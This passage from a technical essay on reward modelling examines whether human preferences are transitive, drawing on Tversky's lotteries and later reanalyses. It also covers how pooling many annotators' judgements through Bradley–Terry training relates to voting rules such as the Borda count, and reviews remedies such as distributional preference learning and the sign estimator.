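Vectors had a large lead over the single score on the original RewardBench with the smaller language model, but that lead has almost disappeared here. The combined model's lead is also small enough to be due to chance or to details of the design. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components of their model, the change in the average ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.6. They highlight better results on questions with several equally good answers, but with the larger language model the scores differ by only one correct answer out of 102 (76 against 75, or 74.51%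 against 73.53%).

Training a language model with the preference models produced larger differences. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the combined model led to a 46.8% win rate, compared with 40.9% for the single score and 42.1% for vectors alone. These figures are for the 2-billion-parameter preference models, with a GPT model as the judge. The combined model also had a different training schedule, which relied more on the scores at first and gradually gave the cyclic part more weight. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, this schedule accounted for 1.75 points of the combined model's win rate, so the change of preference model explains only part of the improvement.

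The separation between scores and cycles was also incomplete. A full separation requires the vectors to average to zero. Otherwise, each reply's log-odds against the average vector act as a second score. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so some of its cyclic component may be an ordinary ranking, and the size of that component does not measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

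## Are human preferences transitive?

Models that can represent cycles are more complicated than models that give each item a single score, and the cycles used to test them in the previous section were artificial. Whether the extra complexity is worthwhile depends on how often real preferences are cyclic. Psychologists have argued about this for more than fifty years, mostly using choices between small gambles. This is hard to settle because a cycle in someone's answers may come from a careless mistake or a change of mind instead of cyclic preferences.

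### Tversky's lotteries

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence for cyclic preferences. He used five lotteries, each of which gave a chance of winning a prize and otherwise paid nothing.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
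| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The prize falls by 25 cents and the chance of winning rises by about four percentage points from each lottery to the next. Tversky displayed the chances on wheels, where 7/24 and 8/24 look similar.

Tversky expected some people to take the better chance if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and the bigger prize otherwise. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Suppose the threshold is 2/24. Someone following the rule prefers a to b, because the chances differ by only 1/24 and a has the bigger prize. For the same reason, they prefer b to c, c to d and d to e. But the differences they ignored add up to 4/24 between a and e, so they prefer e to a.

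In a pretest, eighteen students chose three times between each pair of neighbouring lotteries and three times between a and e. Tversky invited back the eight whose answers tended towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, these eight judged each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of a session, they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

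*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some of Tversky's results. Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Tversky concluded that five of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles in a person's majority choices. Because he had selected the eight for this behaviour, the result could show that such people exist but not how common they are.

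With only 20 answers per pair, some majorities could easily have gone the other way by chance, and Tversky's test did not allow for this correctly. It used the chi-square distribution, a standard way to judge how badly data fit a hypothesis, but that distribution is wrong when the hypothesis consists of inequalities, such as "at least 50%", and the data fall outside them. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis with a corrected test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight participants. A later count found over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. Ranyard and colleagues have since applied more accurate methods and found significant violations for three participants.

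### The adviser and three meeting places

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argued that even a significant violation would not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. In its example, a student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. These are the same rates as in the pure cycle in the previous section.

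The adviser simply picks the place nearer to where she is teaching that day.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Her preferences are transitive every day, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up the days.

Switching between orders cannot explain every set of choices, however. Another student, Bob, has an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. If this adviser always had some order in mind, A would be ahead of B and B ahead of C at least 80% of the time, and on all those occasions A would be ahead of C. The 70% is therefore too low. In general, switching between orders requires

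P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

a condition known as the triangle inequality. Jim's adviser just satisfies it, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, while Bob's adviser reaches 1.1. Weak stochastic transitivity gives the opposite verdict on both of them. With up to five options and no ties allowed, some mixture of orders can reproduce the choices exactly when every group of three satisfies the inequality.

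Jim's adviser is rational, but a model that gives each place a single score still predicts 50% for every pair. The model could fit her choices if it also took the day as an input, much as a reward model takes the prompt as an input. But a prompt rarely contains everything that might change a person's mind between one judgement and the next.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data. Six of the eight participants had choice rates outside the limits it sets, but the violation was clearly significant for only one and right at the 5% threshold for another. Participant 1's rates broke the inequality for six groups of three lotteries, but by 0.15 at most. Chance could explain this (p = 0.34).

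They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's lotteries with the prizes raised to 2007 dollars, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices. Of the 54 sets of answers, two violated the inequality significantly, both from the same student. A test with a 5% threshold could produce two or three such results by chance.

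To check that their test could detect violations, the researchers simulated 1,000 sets of choice rates drawn at random from outside the limits. The test detected 77% of them. It may detect a smaller share of mild violations, because rates drawn at random can be much further outside the limits than those of a person with a mild version of Tversky's pattern.

### Patterns hidden by averages

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cyclic preferences was weak but objected to the test because it relied on choice rates, which do not record which answers a person gave together. The table shows two imaginary people who each compare A, B and C in 100 rounds.

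| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with the order A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with the order C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with the order B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Rounds with A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Rounds with the reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| Total for A over B | 66% | 66% |
| Total for B over C | 67% | 66% |
| Total for C over A | 67% | 66% |

Person 1 never gives a cyclic set of answers, and person 2 always does. Their choice rates are still almost identical, and both sets of rates satisfy the triangle inequality. Tversky's data survive only as choice rates, so nobody can check which person his participants resembled.

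The inequality can also fail when preferences are transitive. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of someone who has a fixed order of preference but chooses wrongly 10% of the time on two of the pairs and 30% of the time on the third. This person picks the option they prefer 90%, 90% and 70% of the time, the same rates as Bob's adviser.

Regenwetter and colleagues' test also assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the person's mixture of orders. Birnbaum found that this assumption did not hold in their data. For 15 of the 18 students, answers from rounds close together were more alike than answers from rounds further apart. People seem to keep much the same preferences for a while and then drift.

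Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a short session and that each answer has some probability e of being a mistake. If a session repeats a question, the two answers differ when exactly one is a mistake, which has probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if people change their answer to 18% of the repeated questions, e is 10%. The researcher can then test whether mistakes at this rate are enough to explain the observed cycles.

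The model also gives a rule of thumb for studies that ask each question only once. Suppose a person's true order is A, B, C, and e is the same for every pair. The answers form a cycle if the person errs only on A against C, or errs on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The total probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e),

which is half the rate of reversals. A person with perfectly transitive preferences who reverses 18% of their answers will therefore produce a cycle in 9% of groups of three.

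In an earlier study by Birnbaum and a colleague, 327 people chose twice between pairs of lotteries like Tversky's. They reversed between 7% and 22% of their answers, depending on the pair. After allowing for mistakes, the researchers estimated that only about 1% of people had truly cyclic preferences among the three lotteries they analysed.

Other gambles produce more cycles. Birnbaum's 2021 experiment used sets of three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. If the gambles' outcomes are independent, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

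Twenty-two people answered each question twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of them showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed signs of changing their preferences during the study. The rule the seven were following is less clear. In an earlier study of 100 people with the same gambles, about 11% of preference patterns were cycles in the direction just described, and about 18% were in the opposite direction.

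### Models that predict cycles

Ranyard and colleagues took a different approach and asked whether a model that implies cycles describes people's choices better than a transitive one. In their main model, a person weighs the difference in prize against the difference in chance. For Tversky's lotteries, the model reduces to

log-odds of choosing the bigger prize = a₀ + a₁ × d,

where d is how many steps apart the two lotteries are in the list. For participant 1, the best fit is 2.52 − 0.98 × d.

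| Steps apart | Predicted choice of the bigger prize | Average observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

Two numbers summarise the ten choice rates quite well. This person prefers the bigger prize when the options are one or two steps apart and the better chance when they are three or four steps apart, so they prefer a to c, c to e and e to a. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds of 1.54 for each single step would add up to 6.2 over four steps, but the log-odds over four steps are −1.4.

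Ranyard and colleagues also fitted a version of Tversky's threshold rule. Among the people whose choices implied a cycle, it was the better description for only a few. Most seem to weigh small differences instead of ignoring them, so Tversky may have been right that cycles occur but wrong about what causes them.

The reanalysis covered 116 people from Tversky's experiment and four replications. In four of the five studies, pretests or other answers from the same people made it possible to predict who would be intransitive. The table shows, for each of two statistical methods, how many people's choices were best described by a model that implies a cycle in their majority choices.

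| Group | People | Likelihood tests | Bayesian comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be intransitive | 29 | 19 | 20 |
| Not predicted to be intransitive | 31 | 4 | 5 |
| Study without predictions | 30 | 11 | 16 |
| Screened out after a pretest, no further data | 26 | – | – |
| Total | 116 | 34 | 41 |

According to the paper's summary, such a model was best for two thirds of participants "for whom predictions can be made", which refers only to the 29 people in the first row. The share is about 30% to 35% of all 116 people, or 38% to 46% of the 90 with data.

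The difference between the first two rows is good evidence that the pattern is a stable trait of certain people rather than a product of random mistakes. It does not rule out switching between orders, because Jim's adviser would produce the same majority cycle every term. To rule out switching, we need cases where the best model also breaks the triangle inequality. The likelihood tests found 18 such cases among the 116 (16%), and the Bayesian comparison found 27 (23%). Tversky designed these lotteries to provoke cycles, so both rates are probably much higher than the rates for ordinary choices.

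Some of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Regenwetter and colleagues' test did not reject switching for participant 1. But Ranyard and colleagues calculate that a model with no restrictions explains the same 200 answers about ten times better than the triangle inequality, and that their own model explains them over a thousand times better still. It is easier for a mixture of orders to pass a test of whether it could have produced the data than to explain the data better than a specific alternative model.

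### What would count as proof

Regenwetter and colleagues want evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" before concluding that preferences are intransitive. Unscreened people would have to answer each question many times and violate a precise model of transitive choice more often than chance allows, in a single test of all the model's conditions. A model with cyclic preferences would also have to explain the data better than their simple one. They recommend letting people say they are indifferent, because if people have to choose, a failed test may show only that they had no strict order, which is compatible with transitivity.

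Birnbaum would accept cyclic patterns as evidence of intransitive preferences if they recurred within sessions more often than the measured error rates can explain. The seven people in the 2021 experiment meet this standard. One of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment may come close. In 12 of 20 rounds, this student chose the bigger prize in all three neighbouring pairs of a chain of four lotteries, but the better chance when comparing the two ends. If the answers were independent and the preferences transitive, the probability of 12 or more such rounds would be at most 0.008. However, with 18 students and five ways to pick four lotteries out of five, a result this unusual could well turn up somewhere by chance.

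Ranyard and colleagues report that a model that implies cyclic preferences fits better than transitive models, especially for people they had identified in advance.

These standards differ less than the conclusions suggest. All three groups accept that most people's choices are compatible with transitive preferences, but they disagree about whether a minority has intransitive ones. The 2021 experiment is the strongest evidence that this minority exists, because it measured the errors directly instead of assuming them.

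### Health and motives

Cycles are uncommon in other settings, even when researchers try to produce them. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, asked 98 economics students to choose between health prospects with three attributes.

| Option | Risk of immediate death | Further years of life | Days of migraine per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
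| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

B is better than A on two attributes, C is better than B on two, and A is better than C on two. Anyone who chooses by counting attributes will therefore prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is a cycle. In this set, 6.1% of the students gave cyclic answers, and in a second set 8.1% did. Random answers would be cyclic 25% of the time. Only one student in the first set and two in the second gave the cycle that comes from counting attributes. The other students with cyclic answers gave the reverse cycle.

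Schmidt and Stolpe balanced the options so that mistakes should produce both cycles about equally often. They found no significant difference, but the test was weak because there were so few cycles. In the first set, all six would have had to go the same way to reach significance. Mistakes could easily account for all the cycles, which is a better reason to doubt that they were real. By the rule of thumb above, cycle rates of 6% to 8% require a reversal rate of only about 12% to 16%, well within the range Birnbaum measured for lotteries.

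People are mostly consistent when they judge their own motives. Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021), in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, gave 250 students pairs of reasons for studying, such as interest in the subject, getting a diploma or meeting friends, and asked which mattered more to them. On average, 5% of each student's groups of three reasons formed a cycle, and about 60% of the students had no cycles. Another 94 students could also answer "equally important", and their average was 4%.

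These figures are weaker evidence against transitivity than the paper's title suggests. Tyumeneva and Vergeles cite an earlier study in which people violated transitivity 4% of the time even when comparing heights and weights, which do have an order, and 12% to 25% of the time when comparing themselves and others on neuroticism. But the cycles in the motivation study were concentrated in a minority of students, which suggests that mistakes were not spread evenly or that some students had no stable order of motives.

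### Judgements of AI outputs

People seem to be less consistent when they judge chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. In the 75 cases where they preferred one reply the first time, they preferred it again in 51, or 68%. If random mistakes reversed the other 32%, each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong. The rule of thumb then implies cycles in 16% of groups of three, even if everyone's preferences are transitive.

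That figure is rough because it comes from a small sample, and some people may have changed their minds in three days rather than made a mistake. People also make fewer mistakes when one reply is much better, which would reduce the number of cycles. Still, the figure shows why a cycle is weak evidence of a cyclic preference when each pair of replies was judged only once, as in most preference datasets.

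With many judgements of each pair, one can estimate how much of the inconsistency is due to chance. Xing did this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two language models. The items here are the models, not individual replies. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the 57,477 comparisons, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models.

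In the Hodge decomposition of these votes, the cyclic component made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds. To find out how much would appear by chance, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which has no cyclic component, to the votes and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes for each pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these datasets and reached 4.2% in 0.8% of them, so the votes probably contain some real inconsistency.

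The practical cost of this inconsistency is tiny. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits per vote compared with a model that matched every pair's voting rate exactly. Part of this loss is noise, because a model with a free choice of rate for each pair also fits the accidents of the sample. The test statistic for the misfit was 70.6, where chance alone would give about 43. Spreading the excess over all the votes gives

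(70.6 − 43) / (2 × 15,001 × log 2) = 0.0013 bits per vote.

For comparison, the pure cycle, with two-to-one majorities all the way round, costs 0.082 bits, about 60 times as much.

Even the small excess may not reflect cyclic preferences in any one person. The votes come from many people and prompts, and pooling them can create a cycle, as adding up the days did for Jim's adviser. Xing found the largest excess for coding prompts, where judging a reply may take more attention, but does not claim limited attention was the cause. The platform also chose which models to pair.

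Pooling can hide cycles as well as create them. A language model's overall win rate averages over thousands of replies, so cycles among the replies to particular prompts may cancel out. The Arena result therefore supports leaderboards that give each language model one score, but it is weaker evidence about reward models, which score individual replies.

Language models that replace human labellers need the same check. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) test AI judges for transitivity, bias towards longer answers, and bias towards answers in a particular position (position bias) in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a collection of 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers. Position bias can produce cycles by itself. If the order within each pair were random, a judge that always picked the answer shown first would give cyclic verdicts in a quarter of all groups of three answers, the same rate as tossing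 a coin.

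## One score for many people

A reward model normally receives a prompt and a reply, but not the identity of the person who judged them. InstructGPT's reward model learned from the judgements of about 40 contractors, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons came from more than 6,400 people. Each score therefore combines the judgements of a group whose members can disagree without any of them being wrong.

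### Majority cycles

As in Si's example, a group can have cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are transitive. If three annotators rank three replies from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

Bradley–Terry training gives all three replies the same score, even though every annotator cares which one is chosen. If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a majority cycle would occur in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. Real annotators share many tastes, which should make such cycles rarer.

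### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by Borda count.

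In Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of comparisons it took part in gives its average win rate. This win rate also determines the order of the scores in Bradley–Terry training.

For example, let three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A.

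| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the first three annotators | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the other two | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Bradley–Terry score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Three of the five annotators rank A first, and A beats each of the other replies by three votes to two. But B gets the highest score. This result is defensible, because two annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones, and critics object that this rewards blandness.

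The effect of near-duplicates is harder to defend. C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which would explain why everyone ranks it just below B. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two and gets the higher score. Adding C makes B the winner, even though nobody likes C best. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so the ranking can depend on how many versions of an answer are in the data.

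Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the size of the majority. Training then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks items by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. Taking a majority vote before training can therefore change which reply the reward model favours, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

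### Why annotators may misreport

The people who like A best can also change the result by lying. If two of them say they prefer C to B, B loses two points and C gains two. The totals become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive is a well-known property of Borda count. Choosing another voting rule would not remove it, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under any rule based on rankings, unless the rule uses chance, allows only two possible winners or lets one voter decide. To gain from misreporting, annotators must care about the outcome and have some idea how others will answer. These conditions seem more likely to hold for a chatbot's users than for hired contractors.

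### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B to A by 10 units. If everyone chooses the reply they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its score is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. But the average utility of A minus that of B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4,

so B is better by 3.4 units on average.

If people sometimes chose the wrong option by mistake, the comparisons would partly reflect how strong their preferences are. Suppose each person instead follows the Bradley–Terry formula with these gaps. The majority then chooses A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always chooses B, so A wins just 44% of the comparisons. But noise doesn't reliably fix this. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit and 30%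 prefer the other by a larger amount. However large that amount is, the first option still wins about 51% of the comparisons.

The figure of 3.4 assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing for everyone. A person's own choices cannot establish this, even if they include choices between gambles, because the unit of each person's utilities is arbitrary. If we divide the minority's utilities by 10, they prefer B by only 1 unit, and average utility favours A by 0.2. To decide between the two answers, we need some other way to compare how much different people care. (We do not need a common zero, because only differences in utility enter the calculation.)

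Aouad and colleagues justify averaging with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and society's preferences match any preference that everyone shares, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, though the theorem does not determine the weights.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. In the example above, everyone chooses the reply they prefer, so the data are the same whether the minority cares as much as the majority or ten times as much. They also show that Borda count replaces each person's utility for an item with the share of items that person likes less. Nobody can express more than "better than everything else", so very strong preferences lose much of their weight.

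Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled judgements makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but some low-income students miss information they need to pay for college.

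The two rankings agree when hidden differences act like random noise that is independent and follows the same distribution for every item. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because some users care about it far more than they care about most other topics. But average utility is not always the better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

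### Learning a distribution of scores

Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each item. In one version, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each item. A reply that some people love and others hate should get a large σ.

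To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²).

A low r² means much of the variation in scores comes from something missing from the model's input. In a test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. A second version of the model, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 was the result for the combined data in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second, r² is useful mainly for comparing datasets under the same version.

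Using the spread of scores can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The second version of their method did so 13% of the time when it scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

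The method detects that judgements of an item vary for some unrecorded reason, but it does not identify the reason. A large σ could come from two groups with different values, two sets of instructions, or people guessing.

### When the fit overrules everyone

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Voting rules are judged by the axioms they satisfy, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one item to another, the preferred item ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result is that ranking.

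When every item can have any score and people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the first axiom but not the second. For example, the majority order of the five annotators above is A, B, C, but the fit puts B first.

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear scoring model, a weighted sum of features, can violate both axioms. The proof covers the logistic, hinge and exponential losses, so switching among them does not help.

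The counterexample uses six items in three nearly identical pairs. For example, suppose replies differ in length and clarity. Two thirds of people care equally about brevity and clarity, and the other third care only about brevity.

| Reply | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| Near-copy of A | 1.99 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| Near-copy of B | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of C | −0.01 | 0.02 |

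Everyone prefers the near-copy of C to C. For the majority, its greater clarity outweighs its being shorter, and the minority prefers it because it is shorter. The two groups disagree about every other pair.

If people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of about 0.46 and clarity a weight of about 0.02. The near-copy of C then scores about 0.004 less than C, even though everyone prefers the near-copy. The disputed pairs largely determine the weights, because C and its near-copy are too similar for their comparison to have much influence. Everyone places B between A and C, so the best fit for the disputed pairs spaces the three replies evenly. Length already does this with its values of 2, 1 and 0, so clarity gets almost no weight.

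The problem can persist with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a scoring model can still rank two items against a unanimous preference when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Changing the data worked better. A linear model matches every unanimous preference if the differences between compared items have the same length and point in all directions equally often, though it can still violate majority consistency. Real comparisons are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

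These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. The two options reversed in the counterexample are also nearly identical, so ranking them wrongly does little harm. Unanimity is also rare in a large group. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that an AI system should follow.

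Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks the item that wins the most majority contests among those that some set of weights can put there without changing the positions already filled or reversing a unanimous preference. The restriction on unanimous preferences is necessary because, as they also prove, no linear rule based only on majority verdicts can always respect unanimity.

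The rule satisfies both axioms and runs reasonably fast. It requires the majority's choice on every pair and a list of the unanimous preferences, but preference datasets usually contain only one judgement of each pair. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and did not try to outperform existing reward models. A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), reports a method that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model and can handle majority cycles. How to run the method efficiently with many items is still an open question.

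### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues aim to rank items by average utility. To make this ranking recoverable, they assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person whose utility gap between A and B is e above the average gap m, there is then another whose gap is e below it. If both follow the Bradley–Terry formula, their probabilities of choosing A add up to more than 1 exactly when m is positive. The majority therefore always chooses the item with the higher average utility.

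Even under this assumption, the standard fit can get the order wrong because it gives people unequal influence. In a simplified linear setting, Aouad and colleagues show that people with firm opinions count for less, because each person's weight is the average of P × (1 − P) across pairs, where P is the person's probability of choosing the first item. P × (1 − P) is 0.24 for a pair where the person chooses one item 60% of the time, and about 0.01 where they choose it 99% of the time.

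The sign estimator minimizes the number of choices that the scores put in the wrong order, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. The same approach gave the order A, B, C in Xing's example of uneven attention, but here it is applied to a scoring model. Finding the exact answer is again NP-hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training.

A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each a language model given a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The standard fit ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the true average utility, and the sign estimator 8%. The simulated utilities were not exactly symmetric, which suggests that the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But the simulated people had fairly similar preferences, and real annotators may differ in ways that violate the symmetry assumption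 more.

The assumption fails when a minority has strong preferences. In the 60/40 example, the average gap is −3.4, so 60% of people are 4.4 above it and 40% are 6.6 below it. If everyone chooses what they prefer, the sign estimator puts A first, just as the standard fit does. It also recovers only the order of average utilities, not the distances between them.

### Unreliable annotators

Annotators also differ in how carefully they answer. In the experiment with tilted bars, the most sensitive person was six times as sensitive as the least. *Relatively Rational*, a workshop paper, describes an algorithm that estimates each annotator's reliability together with the scores. With r for an annotator's reliability, the model is

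log-odds of A over B = r × (s_A − s_B).

If one annotator's log-odds are 2 and 1 on two pairs, and another's are 1 and 0.5 on the same two pairs, the first is twice as reliable. Only ratios of reliability can be estimated, because the unit of the scores is arbitrary.

The algorithm assumes that all annotators share the same utilities. An annotator with unusual tastes would often disagree with the shared scores and so appear unreliable, even if they answered every question the same way each time. The algorithm would then give their answers less weight, though their disagreement might be worth knowing about.

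### Hidden groups

Another approach is to sort annotators into groups and learn separate scores for each group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that this can be impossible with only one pairwise comparison per person. Suppose half of people give A, B and C utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Their pooled choices split evenly on every pair, as they would if everyone were indifferent, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two cases.

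Asking each person to pick the best of all three does distinguish these two groups from indifferent people. With the same logistic noise, the first group picks A 87% of the time, B 12% and C 2%, and the second group's shares for A and C are swapped. Together they choose A 44% of the time, C 44% and B, the compromise, 12%, while indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

If enough people each choose once among three options, their choices are enough to recover how tastes are distributed. This assumes that utilities are linear, that the options vary enough, and that people's tastes are unrelated to the options they see. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* reports a related proof that two-way comparisons give no information about correlations in people's preferences, while rankings of three options do.

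The impossibility can disappear under stronger assumptions about the groups. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that if there are exactly two groups and each follows the Bradley–Terry formula, pairwise choice rates over enough items determine both sets of scores, except in special cases. Collecting many comparisons from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the scoring model.

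Chidambaram and colleagues tested their method on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. The method alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and training a language model for each group. When people chose between two options, accuracy was 52% and 55% for the opposed groups and 65% for the third. When they chose among three, accuracy rose to 58% for both opposed groups but fell to 63% for the third. These results were still below the 71% to 77% reached by training on large datasets with the true group labels.

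Asking the same person twice provides different information. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares three explanations of an even split.

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups with firm, opposite preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
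| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices provide only the first column of figures, which is the same in all three cases. Repeating questions to the same person reveals the two firm groups, and letting people decline to choose separates wavering from having no preference. A developer could do both for a small part of a dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise finds that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough for a partial correction towards average utility.

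### The case for pooling

All these remedies need stronger assumptions or more information about each person, and individual annotators often provide little. In HelpSteer3, each pair received three to five judgements, but each annotator made only about 20 to 30 in total. That is far too few to train a separate reward model for each person, although the pooled judgements are enough to train a good one.

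Dividing people into groups also has a drawback, because each group's model learns from less data. When Aouad and colleagues sorted their simulated people into two groups, the estimate of average utility improved on the standard fit. With three or five groups, the estimate got worse again, possibly because each group had too little data.

Pooling works best when people mostly agree. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, predicted the choices of new contractors almost as well as those of the contractors whose data they were trained on. In such cases, most disagreement may be error, which pooling helps to average out. But those contractors were a small, hired group, and the public may disagree more.

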